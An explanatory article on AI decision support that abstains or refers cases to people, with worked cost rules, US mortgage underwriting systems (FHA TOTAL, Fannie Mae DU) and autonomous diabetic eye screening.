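# AI decision support in finance and medicine: traceability, explicit assumptions and "cannot decide" outputs

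## What decision support is and what it means for a system to abstain

Decision support is software that gives a person a score, a finding or a recommendation for a decision about a particular case. Banks use it on loan applications, hospitals on scans and laboratory results, and screening programmes on images of people who have no symptoms. Much of this software uses a statistical model that developers fitted to past cases.

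In one invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank's software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers, estimates her chance of default at 4% and recommends approval. An underwriter, the employee who judges the risk of a loan, approves the application, refuses it or asks for another payslip. In a second invented example, a man with a cough has a chest X-ray at a hospital. Software marks a patch on the left lung and gives pneumonia a score of 72 out of 100, and a physician decides whether to prescribe antibiotics.

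In both cases the software makes a recommendation and a person decides, committing the bank or the hospital and answering for the decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the output of a loan system as a decision, approved or denied. That description fits a lender that pays out with no human check, but not the bank with the underwriter. Even at that bank, the software can in effect end up making the decisions without any change to its code, if an underwriter with forty files to clear by evening agrees with every recommendation.

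Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when it is wrong, so a person who checks the software is not an independent safeguard. A physician who would read nine in ten difficult X-rays correctly when working alone may correct far fewer than nine in ten of the software's mistakes after seeing its findings. People can also trust a system too little. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people distrusted a system after watching it make mistakes.

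### Traceability, assumptions, explanation and abstention

Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct a decision from its decision record, which stores the inputs, the model version, the output, what the person did and the reasons they gave. An explicit assumption is a stated condition that must hold for the output to be valid, for example that the X-ray shows an adult chest from the front. An explanation is information about why a system produced an output. Abstention is a "cannot decide" output, in which the system declines to give an answer on a case. If the system also hands the case to a named next decision-maker, usually a person, the abstention is a deferral.

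A system can have any of these without the rest. A bank may store every application, score and underwriter's note for years, yet use a model that scores every application it receives, with no stated limits and no reasons for its scores. An auditor could then trace the woman's mortgage application through the bank but not find out why her score was 4%. An X-ray tool's manual may restrict it to adults, while the tool still returns a finding on a six-year-old's chest, with no log or explanation. Another lender's software may print a reason such as "debts high relative to income" beside each score but save neither the score nor the reason. An image reader may show "cannot decide" on one scan in ten, with no reason, no record and no statement of the conditions under which its other findings hold.

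An explanation can also be false. Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of an explanation as a separate principle. A system can give reasons that a loan officer understands but that do not reflect how the software produced the score. They also distinguish the accuracy of the explanation from that of the output, so an explanation can be true or false whether or not the recommendation is correct.

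Some designs combine these properties. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the premises that a question requires and label each one as given, inferred or missing. A second step checks which premises the question supports, and the model then answers from those alone. If an essential premise is missing, it gives a conditional answer or states that the exact value cannot be determined. For the mortgage, the output might read, "If the second job is permanent, the income is sufficient; without proof of that, cannot decide." The experiments cover only mathematical word problems, where a premise is usually either in the text or not. Loan files and X-rays rarely show so clearly whether a premise is supported.

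### Five outputs that look alike

The words "cannot decide" on a screen can stand for five different situations, and each calls for a different next step.

| Situation | Loan application | Chest X-ray | What the recipient does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain between answers | The file is complete, but the estimated risk lies close to the bank's limit | A shadow fits pneumonia and heart failure about equally well | Decides on own judgement, or seeks a second opinion or a different test; running the same input again gains nothing |
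| Information missing | No proof of income from one of two jobs | No earlier image for comparison | Obtains the missing item and runs the case again |
| Input unreadable | The scan of the payslip is a blur | The patient moved during the exposure | Repeats the scan or image; if that fails too, examines the case by other means |
| Case outside the intended use | A farm loan, in software for salaried home buyers | A child's chest, in a tool for adults | Sets the software aside and uses a process that covers the case, such as manual underwriting (assessment by a human underwriter) or a specialist's reading |
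| Refusal on policy grounds | The bank keeps applications from its own staff away from the software | The hospital keeps images for court cases away from the software | Passes the case to the person whom the policy names, and reads nothing about the applicant or patient into the refusal |

Confusing an abstention caused by poor or missing data with one caused by a borderline case can do harm. A physician who mistakes a blurred image for a borderline lung finding may start treatment because of a camera fault. An underwriter who mistakes a missing payslip for a sign of a doubtful applicant may refuse a sound loan.

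Research on the reject option, the technical name for a model's ability to abstain, divides abstentions differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types. Ambiguity rejection covers cases in which the model cannot recover the right answer, for example because two classes overlap or the data lack a needed feature. Novelty rejection covers cases too unlike the training data, whether because of an unusual patient or a broken sensor. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps the same division. It suits engineers, who need one signal for doubt between answers and another for distance from the training data. But it is too coarse for the recipient, because it groups a missing payslip with a borderline applicant, and a blurred X-ray with a child's X-ray.

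How a system is built limits what it can report. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one design that filters cases before they reach the model and another that checks the model's output afterwards. A filter can stop an unreadable image or a case outside the intended use, and the reason for the missing prediction is then clear. But it cannot use the model's confidence, so it will miss the borderline lung case. A system that reports all five situations separately will therefore usually need several checks, each with its own message.

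Because language models produce free text, the reason for an abstention is harder to identify. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) sorts abstentions by whether they stem from the question, the model's knowledge or human values, and policy refusals belong in the last group. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the three kinds partly share an internal representation in two small models. One remedy is to require the model to give a reason code when it refuses. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from documents, requires separate codes for ambiguous, contradictory and missing information, among others. Such codes help only when the model abstains, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models of that year often gave a definite answer when they should have abstained. Missing information does not always justify abstention, because in a determinable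 case the known facts settle the matter whatever the missing ones turn out to be.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

For doubt between answers, the basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked it out in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer nothing, and an abstention c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is the cheaper course when that figure reaches c, which gives the rule in the form that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses:

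abstain if p ≤ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2. The system answers only when the probability is above 0.8, and it acts the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. If the score of 72 on the man's X-ray is a true probability, answering "pneumonia" has an average loss of 0.28, which is more than 0.2, so the system should abstain. If c is above 0.5, a two-class system should never abstain, because even a coin toss has an average loss of only 0.5.

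Chow's rule charges a fixed price for abstaining and ignores what happens to the case next. In a bank or a hospital somebody still has to decide it, and that person also makes mistakes. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the extended rule, which compares the machine's expected loss with the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Let m be the machine's probability of error on the case, h the reviewer's, L the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. A machine answer costs mL on average, and a referral costs hL + R. Dividing by L gives:

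refer if m > h + R/L

Suppose an error costs 200, a review costs 10 and the reviewer errs on 10% of such cases. Referring a case then has an expected cost of 30, with 20 from the reviewer's errors and 10 from the review. The machine's answer has the same expected cost when its error probability is 15%, so the system should refer cases above that threshold. (Soen and colleagues also refer cases at exactly 15%.) At 12%, the reviewer would be slightly more accurate than the machine, but the system should still answer because the gain in accuracy is worth 4 and the review costs 10. If the reviewer never erred, the threshold would fall to 5%, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.05.

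This version assigns the same loss to every error, but a hospital may well weigh errors differently. Suppose a false negative, which misses a condition that is present, has a loss of 500, and a false positive, which reports a condition that is absent, has a loss of 50. A "no pneumonia" output with a 10% chance of being wrong then has an expected loss of 50, while a "pneumonia" output with the same chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 5. Comparing expected losses still works, but a single threshold on the probability of error no longer does.

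The second decision-maker can also be a model, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same comparison for that case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider several possible decision-makers, where the system should pick the one with the lowest expected loss plus fee. They add that the choice depends on what each decision-maker gets to see. An underwriter who is a poor choice with only the application may be the best choice once the bank buys a further document, provided that the document prevents more in losses than it costs.

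### Counting the errors of the whole system

Three measures describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives an answer. The selective error rate is the error rate on the answered cases only. Whole-system error is the error rate over all cases, including those it refers to a person.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the system answers 800 and gets 2% of them wrong. It refers the other 200 to a reviewer, and would have got 25% of those wrong. Coverage is 80% and the selective error rate is 2%. The total number of errors depends on how the reviewer handles the referred cases. The last column uses the costs from the example above, 200 for an error and 10 for a review.

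| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | All errors | Whole-system error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 | 50 | 66 | 6.6% | 13,200 |
| Referral to a reviewer who errs on 10% | 16 | 20 | 36 | 3.6% | 9,200 |
| Referral to a reviewer who errs on 30% | 16 | 60 | 76 | 7.6% | 17,200 |

The selective error rate is 2% under both reviewers, so if a vendor quotes only that figure, the buyer cannot tell whether abstention nearly halves the errors or adds ten. Referral reduces errors if the reviewer errs on fewer than 25% of the referred cases. After accounting for the cost of reviews, referral is worthwhile only if that rate is below 20%.

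Which cases the system refers matters as much as who reviews them. Had it picked the 200 at random, referral would have removed about 13 of the machine's 66 errors and the careful reviewer would have added 20 new ones, for a total of about 73, which is worse than no referral. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ranking, which puts every case the machine gets wrong behind every case it gets right. In this example, a perfect ranking would put all 66 errors among the 200 referred cases and leave only the reviewer's 20. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall in accuracy on the answered cases the selective classification gap, which here is 2 percentage points at 80% coverage. Part of any such gap cannot be removed, because some cases remain ambiguous for every model.

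### What the arithmetic assumes about people

Evaluators usually get figures like the 10% and 30% by taking decisions that people made without the machine and inserting them wherever the machine abstains. This assumes that people decide referred cases as well as they would without the machine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) identify this as the standard assumption of such simulations and test it with 259 clinicians.

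A notice that the software has abstained may make a reader look harder, or it may lead them to expect little of interest. In an experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and their accuracy rose when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The wording of a referral can thus change h in the rule above, and an estimate of h from unaided work may be too high or too low.

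### Calibration and learning to defer

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 80% of the X-rays to which it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia should show pneumonia. Both rules compare such a probability with a threshold, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to its predictions on a group of loans but is right on 80% of them. Because its estimated error of 5% is below the 15% threshold, it answers them all, although the true error is 20% and every loan should go to the underwriter.

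Developers can correct the scores against cases with known outcomes, but Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual corrections rescale the scores without much changing their order. If a bank sets its threshold from costs, recalibration moves the threshold to the right place. If it only has enough staff to review 200 files in every 1,000, recalibration will barely change which 200 they receive.

A system that abstains when its confidence is low may rank cases in the wrong order. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, gives the condition under which a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases, which is that no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the cases above it. In tests on film ratings, online shopping and clinical triage, the condition almost always held when the uncertainty came from missing data. It failed on film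 ratings when viewers' tastes had changed over time, and confidence based on the number of past observations then broke the condition as often as random abstention did. None of the data concerned loans, but lenders could face a similar problem. After a sharp rise in interest rates, a model may assign high confidence because its records include thousands of similar borrowers, yet be wrong about most of the new ones.

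Learning to defer trains a system to choose between answering a case itself and referring it to a particular expert. In the method from Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the training data contain the expert's past answers as well as the correct ones. The method adds "refer" to the real classes as one more class, and training raises its score on cases that the expert got right. Once trained, the system refers a case whenever "refer" scores at least as high as every real class. It can therefore answer a case it is unsure about when the expert tends to do even worse on such cases.

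Most work of this kind assumes that the expert's reliability is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If a reviewer's overall error rate rose by the same 11 points, from 10% to 21%, the threshold in the worked example would move from 15% to 26%. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts to the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, and it outperformed a fixed version in simulations. This requires someone to check the reviewer's decisions soon after they are made. A radiology department might manage that, but a mortgage lender may wait years to find out whether an approval was a mistake.

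## Mortgage underwriting systems that refer applications to a human

The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgage lenders against losses when borrowers default. For almost every new loan it insures, the lender must first run the application through a scoring algorithm called TOTAL (Technology Open to Approved Lenders). The result largely determines whether a human underwriter has to assess the borrower's credit. The FHA changed its referral rules in 2013, 2016 and 2019, and the 2016 change allowed three economists to estimate the effects of human review. Fannie Mae, a federally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders, has its own underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter (DU).

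### How TOTAL sorts applications

A lender reaches TOTAL through an automated underwriting system, a separate program that submits the data and returns the result with messages for the lender. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* that TOTAL takes more than a hundred inputs, including the applicant's monthly income, the loan amount, and the house's sale price and appraised value. HUD's analysts fitted the score to the repayment records of past borrowers. In *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, Hoffberg and Reeder (2023) define a bad outcome as an early default that ends in a claim on the FHA's insurance fund. The analysts left the state of the economy out of the scoring so that FHA credit would not tighten in a recession.

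Applications that score above a threshold typically receive "Accept", and those below it receive "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, an "Accept" means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless its handbook requires the lender to downgrade the case. A "Refer" means a Direct Endorsement underwriter, whom the FHA authorises to approve loans for insurance, must underwrite the loan. A lender may not accept or deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment.

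The last rule restricts refusals more than approvals. After a "Refer", the lender cannot reject the applicant until a person has reviewed the case. After an "Accept", the lender must still follow the handbook, but nobody has to reassess the borrower's credit. Under an older FHA user guide, an underwriter did not have to review the credit part of an accepted application but still had to review the appraisal of the house.

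TOTAL has a single threshold, and an application just below it gets the same "Refer" as one far below it. "Refer" therefore has little to do with doubt, unlike a referral from a system that follows Chow's rule, which singles out borderline cases. In effect, the software can approve an applicant's credit, but only a person can refuse it. An underwriter may approve a sound borrower whom TOTAL scored too low, but a risky borrower whom it scored too high gets no second assessment unless a check of the documents reveals a problem.

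HUD can count the second kind of mistake. Hoffberg and Reeder examined nearly 5.8 million loans that the FHA had approved through TOTAL since 2004, of which about 450,000, or 7.8%, ended badly. If the scores had no predictive value, the lowest-scoring tenth of loans would contain 10% of the bad ones. It contained 16% under the first version of TOTAL, 30% under the second and 25% under the third. The third version performed better than the second once Hoffberg and Reeder controlled for unemployment, house prices and mortgage rates, so the apparent decline may reflect economic conditions in the years when lenders used it.

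Rejections of applicants who would have repaid are much harder to count. Most applicants who fail to get approval never take out an FHA loan, and Hoffberg and Reeder note that FHA records alone cannot show how they would have repaid. The 7.8% therefore describes only approved loans, and the combined error of TOTAL and its underwriters is unknown.

### Desktop Underwriter separates high risk from "cannot assess"

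DU estimates the risk that a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors, including past delinquencies, credit card use, the borrower's equity and savings, the type of property and the ratio of debt payments to income. Low-risk factors can offset high-risk ones. TOTAL has one output for all applications it does not accept, but DU has several, two of which are relevant here.

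| Output | What it means | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|
| TOTAL: "Accept" | The score is high enough | Completes the file without manual underwriting, unless the handbook requires a downgrade |
| TOTAL: "Refer" | The application did not qualify for "Accept" | Has an authorised underwriter assess the loan |
| DU: "Refer with Caution" | The risk is too high for a loan approved through DU | Checks and corrects the data, resubmits, and may then underwrite manually if the type of loan allows it |
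| DU: "Out of Scope" | DU cannot assess this product, mortgage or borrower | Must underwrite manually |

Fannie Mae defines "Refer with Caution" and "Out of Scope" in the Selling Guide, its rulebook for lenders. *B3-2-07* (2019), from the December 2019 edition, describes a "Refer with Caution" loan as one whose risk Fannie Mae does not accept for Desktop Underwriter (DU) loans. The "Out of Scope" topic, dated April 2009 and reproduced by the commercial mortgage site Homebuyer.com in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, describes submissions in which DU is "unable to underwrite the particular product, mortgage, or borrower". The current contents list in Fannie Mae's *Chapter B3-2, Desktop Underwriter (DU)* still has a separate topic for each result.

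In the terms used so far, only "Out of Scope" is an abstention, and it belongs to the row for cases outside the intended use. The underwriter learns nothing from it about the borrower's risk and has to begin the assessment from the start. "Refer with Caution" is an unfavourable answer, which gives the underwriter reason to look for an error in the data or a fact that would excuse a poor record.

The Selling Guide sets out what lenders should do when the system returns "Refer with Caution". They should check that the income, assets and debts in the submission are correct, check the credit report for errors, and find out whether extenuating circumstances caused serious credit problems. If new or corrected data still produce "Refer with Caution", the lender may underwrite the loan manually and sell it to Fannie Mae on that basis.

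Lenders have a financial reason to avoid approving referred applications. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae warrants that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules, and may have to buy it back if it does not. Fannie Mae waives part of this warranty for qualifying loans processed through Desktop Underwriter (DU), its underwriting software. *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* excludes "Refer with Caution" loans from the waiver. It also excludes "Out of Scope" loans, even when the underwriter believes that the lender should approve them. Approving a referred application therefore exposes the lender to a liability it would not carry on a qualifying loan that DU had approved, so even an accurate underwriter might refuse borderline cases.

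Lenders can also avoid a referral by resubmitting the application. This is legitimate when they are correcting data-entry errors or mistakes in a credit report, but they can also adjust the figures until DU approves. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes a warning message for an unusually high number of resubmissions, which may indicate data manipulation. The warning does not change DU's recommendation.

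According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), each resubmission updates DU's reports with the latest data and the date and time. DU archives a case 270 days after its last update or 540 days after its creation, whichever comes first, and nobody can restore it afterwards. To run the case again, the lender must create a new file, which DU assesses under the policies then in force. An auditor who investigates a default in the fourth year of a mortgage therefore cannot reproduce the original recommendation and depends on what the lender kept. Fannie Mae requires lenders to keep documents that support their assessment and says it has no duty to store DU casefiles for them.

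### Three years of compulsory referral

From April 2013, the FHA required lenders to underwrite many loans manually even if TOTAL returned "Accept". The rule covered applicants with a credit score below 620, which is low on the usual US scale of 300 to 850, and a debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) above 43%. Lenders had to downgrade an "Accept" for these applicants to "Refer". HUD withdrew the rule with effect from 22 August 2016, after which lenders could rely on the "Accept" (Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld, 2019, *HUD updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard*).

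In the latest version of their paper, the economists Gao, Yi and Zhang use the withdrawal as a natural experiment. They matched data on nearly all FHA-insured loans with federal records of borrowers' income and race.

The method starts from bunching, the economists' term for loans clustering around a threshold. Under the 2013 rule, a low-score household with a ratio of 45% could avoid manual underwriting by borrowing less to bring the ratio down to 43%. Such a rule leads to an excess of loans just under 43% and a shortage above it. Gao and colleagues, in the May 2024 draft, found that the loans spread out again after August 2016, with more low-score loans above the threshold and fewer immediately below it.

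To estimate the effect, the economists needed to know how many loans lenders would have made at each ratio if the rule had stayed. They based this on lending to borrowers whom the rule never affected, those with high credit scores and those with low scores but very low debt ratios. In an invented example, lenders made 100 loans a month to low-score borrowers with ratios between 45% and 46% before the change and 210 after it, while lending to the unaffected borrowers grew by 5%. The economists would have expected 105 loans, so they would attribute the other 105 to the rule's removal. If they expected 100 loans just below 43% and lenders made only 90, they would attribute a loss of 10 to it. When they add up the gains and losses across all ratios, a borrower who merely moved from 43% to 45% counts once as a loss and once as a gain, so only new loans remain.

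The method depends on the control group. If the debt ratios of high-score and low-score borrowers would have diverged in 2016 even without the policy, the method would count that divergence as an effect of the policy. As a check, Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation for a year without a policy change, and it predicted the distribution well.

### What happened when the referrals stopped

Ending compulsory referral raised the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3%. Lending more than doubled among the borrowers directly affected, who had low scores and high ratios.

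Gao and colleagues then compared delinquency before and after the change. They subtracted the change among high-score borrowers from the change among low-score borrowers, once for loans above the 43% threshold and once for loans below it. Neither comparison showed a rise in delinquency, which had a baseline rate of 5.9%. They also compared low-score, high-ratio loans with all the other groups and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Delinquency did not rise in the areas where unemployment grew most, or over a longer period that included the pandemic. These results are evidence against a large increase, though they cannot rule out a small one.

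The study found no sign that loans at a given score and ratio were worse after underwriters were withdrawn, as they should have been if underwriters had been picking out the bad risks. Suppose TOTAL accepts 200 applications, of which 6% would go delinquent, and manual underwriting approves half of them regardless of who would repay. Manual underwriting then prevents 6 delinquencies and blocks 94 loans that the borrowers would have repaid. The review is worth having only if a delinquency costs nearly 16 times as much as a sound loan brings in.

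The insured pool as a whole did become riskier, because it now held more risky borrowers. The latest version of the paper gives the rise in average delinquency as "1.61%", which makes sense as a proportion of the existing rate. On the 5.9% baseline, it would take delinquency to about 6.0%. The added loans would then go delinquent about two and a half times as often as the average loan, which is plausible for this group. The draft of May 2024 instead gives the rise as 1.61 percentage points, which cannot be right. The policy added 1.10% to the dollar volume of FHA loans, so even if every added loan had gone delinquent, the average would have risen by only about one point, and borrowers who moved to higher ratios could not plausibly make up the difference. Gao and colleagues estimate that the FHA could cover the extra risk by raising its annual insurance premium by 1.82 hundredths of a percentage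 point, or about $36 a year on a loan of $200,000. Lower-risk borrowers would pay part of that increase.

Lending grew by 14% among higher-income borrowers but only 4% among lower-income ones, and by 11% among White borrowers but only 1% among Black borrowers. Gao and colleagues used a model of borrowers' and lenders' choices to separate the causes. Differences in lenders' approvals explained 32% of the racial gap, and differences in demand for the loans explained most of the rest. Approvals explained a larger share of the income gap. Removing a human check did little to increase lending to the groups that many advocates of wider access to credit want to help, although delinquency on comparable loans did not detectably rise in any of those groups.

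### How far the result reaches

The FHA chose which loans to refer by applying a fixed rule to two numbers, without using the model's own uncertainty, so the experiment does not test abstention by the model. It also provides no evidence about applications that TOTAL itself referred, because those went to an underwriter both before and after August 2016. It covers only loans that TOTAL had already rated good enough, where a second opinion should be least useful.

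Under compulsory referral, lenders also had to meet the FHA's full documentation requirements for manual underwriting, and they feared lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid out on false statements. Lenders may have felt safer with an approval from an FHA-endorsed algorithm than with one from an employee. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16% at banks and 11% at other lenders, which Gao and colleagues assume to be less worried about regulators. Some of the missing loans before 2016 may therefore reflect lenders' caution, without any underwriter having assessed the borrower. However, fear of regulators does not explain the delinquency result. If the underwriters' extra information had been valuable, loans should have performed worse without it.

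Two simpler explanations, that underwriters had just been short of time and that the change mainly attracted new lenders, fit the data less well. Lending grew more in the less busy markets, but a shortage of time should have made it grow most where applications were surging. Existing lenders made 81% of the low-score, high-ratio loans after the change.

### The partial return of referral in 2019

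In March 2019 HUD announced that TOTAL would again send more applications to underwriters. Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld report that HUD did this because the FHA had been insuring more loans that combined several risks, and that HUD believed the 2016 withdrawal had contributed to the increase. In fiscal year 2018 about a quarter of FHA home-purchase loans went to borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 50%, and average credit scores were at their lowest since 2008. Cash-out refinancing, in which a homeowner takes a larger mortgage and keeps the difference, had risen by 60%.

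These figures concern the mix of loans. Gao and colleagues found no rise in delinquency among loans of a given kind, while HUD was worried about an increase in the risky kinds. Both can be true, and an insurer with a fund to protect has good reason to care about the mix. But compulsory review changes the mix only indirectly. If underwriters cannot tell which high-ratio borrowers will repay, review reduces risk mainly by reducing lending, and a stricter threshold or a higher premium would do that more openly.

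Under the 2013 rule, lenders knew the two cutoffs and applied the downgrade themselves. In 2019 HUD changed the scorecard instead, and did not publish which combinations of credit score and debt-to-income ratio would produce a "Refer". Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld could only infer that scores below 640 with ratios above 50% would probably do so. Withholding the cutoffs makes it harder to adjust an application to pass, and should prevent applications from clustering at a cutoff as they did at 43%. However, it also means that an underwriter who receives a "Refer" has no explicit assumption to check.

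HUD's current description of TOTAL does not include the 620 and 43% cutoffs or any replacement for them. Currently, a "Refer" generally requires manual underwriting, and an "Accept" does not unless Handbook 4000.1 calls for a manual downgrade.

### When a human reviewer adds information

A randomized experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams also favoured algorithmic over human underwriting. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, the algorithm did better on the riskier and more complex loans. It approved fewer of them, charged higher interest rates and had lower default rates. By contrast, the end of compulsory human review at the FHA led to more loans, with little change in interest rates or delinquency.

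The difference may lie in the underwriters' incentives. The car-loan lenders competed for loans in auctions, and Gao and colleagues report evidence that the algorithm reduced the conflicts of interest that came with winning them. An underwriter under pressure to win business will tend to approve too many loans, while an FHA underwriter whose employer fears a lawsuit will tend to approve too few. Neither would be departing from the algorithm because of better knowledge of the borrower. Gao and colleagues also cite research in which loan officers responded to lending-volume targets, and a study by Berg (2015) in which human risk managers reduced delinquency. Berg's result would fit this explanation if the risk managers' jobs did not depend on making the loan, but this is not clear from the summary.

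A better reason to refer a case is that the software lacks relevant information. If a credit report lists a debt that belongs to someone else, Fannie Mae's Selling Guide tells the underwriter to have the credit agency correct it and then resubmit the case. If there is too little time for that, or if extenuating circumstances explain the bad record, the lender may underwrite the loan manually. New facts can also count against the applicant. If a credit report shows a foreclosure that DU failed to detect, the lender has to establish whether the loan still complies. In each of these situations, the underwriter has a specific item to check, and the result can change the decision.

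The 2013 rule gave underwriters no such item. They learned from it only that a borrower had a low score and a high debt ratio, both of which TOTAL had already taken into account. They could still collect further documents and form an impression of the applicant, but Gao and colleagues conclude that for most borrowers in this market the extra material did not noticeably improve the assessment of risk. Human discretion may contribute more in trade credit than in a standardised mortgage file, because a firm that sells goods on credit may know that a customer has just lost its main buyer long before any late payment appears in the data. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomized experiment on AI-based lending models among such trade creditors.

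To find out whether its reviewers add information, a lender has to see what happens to the loans they would have refused. It could send a random sample of accepted applications to underwriters, record their verdicts, and make the loans regardless. If the loans the underwriters wanted to refuse defaulted no more often than the rest, the review would be turning customers away without lowering the default rate. The lender would lose money on some bad loans and wait a long time for the result.

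## Automated eye screening when the image is too poor to read

In eye screening, a referral works only if the patient makes a second trip, because the next person to decide is usually an eye doctor at another site. An underwriter who receives a "Refer" from TOTAL, by contrast, already has the applicant's file.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the schedule. Autonomous screening moves the examination to the family doctor's office. A member of staff photographs the retinas, software analyzes the photographs,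 and the patient gets a result at the same visit without a doctor looking at the images.

### How IDx-DR works

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, a first algorithm checks whether they cover the right part of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they fail, it shows the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If they pass, a second algorithm checks for signs such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits and combines them into a single result. The result is either more than mild retinopathy, which calls for an eye doctor, or no more than mild retinopathy, which calls for another screening in a year. If the photographs never pass, the system outputs "insufficient image quality", an abstention based on the photographs rather than on the second algorithm's confidence.

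The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded those photographs to provide the reference. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the patients with disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). It returned a result for 96.1% of the participants who had a reference grade. At least one of the investigators worked for IDx, the company that developed the system.

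In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026). The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and notes that the manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts liability by contract.

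### How to count the unreadable cases

The trial's sensitivity and specificity are based on 819 participants. Another 33 had a reference grade, but the system returned "insufficient image quality" for them, and 10 of these 33 had the disease.

Among the 819, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. (The published specificity is slightly higher than these counts give because the investigators corrected for deliberately enrolling extra people likely to have the disease.) If the clinic refers all 33 unreadable cases to an eye doctor, the 10 diseased patients among them count as found, and sensitivity becomes 183 out of 208. The other 23 count as unnecessary referrals, so specificity falls to 556 out of 644. If none of the 33 sees an eye doctor, the programme finds only 173 of the 208 diseased patients.

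When 4% of cases are unreadable, the choice of method makes a modest difference. In a hypothetical clinic, 200 patients have the disease and 800 do not, and a quarter of the photographs in each group are unreadable. Among patients with readable photographs, the software detects 132 of the 150 who have the disease and clears 540 of the 600 who do not.

| How the unreadable cases count | Trial: sensitivity | Trial: specificity | Invented clinic: sensitivity | Invented clinic: specificity |
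|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% | 88% | 90% |
| As referrals | 88.0% | 86.3% | 91% | 67.5% |
| As patients whom nobody examines | 83.2% | 86.3% | 66% | 67.5% |

Counting rejections as referrals raises sensitivity, so a manufacturer could improve that figure by rejecting more photographs. Software that rejected every photograph would reach 100% sensitivity. But rejecting more photographs also lowers specificity and adds to eye doctors' workload. The invented clinic would refer 442 of its 1,000 patients, 250 of them only because their photographs were unreadable.

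Some evaluations still leave out images that are too poor to read. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) excluded 21.1% of its 2,094 images "for different reasons" before calculating accuracy.

### Rejected images in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's retinal software. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses normally sent photographs of patients' eyes away and could wait up to ten weeks for a reading, while the software could in principle return a result in ten minutes.

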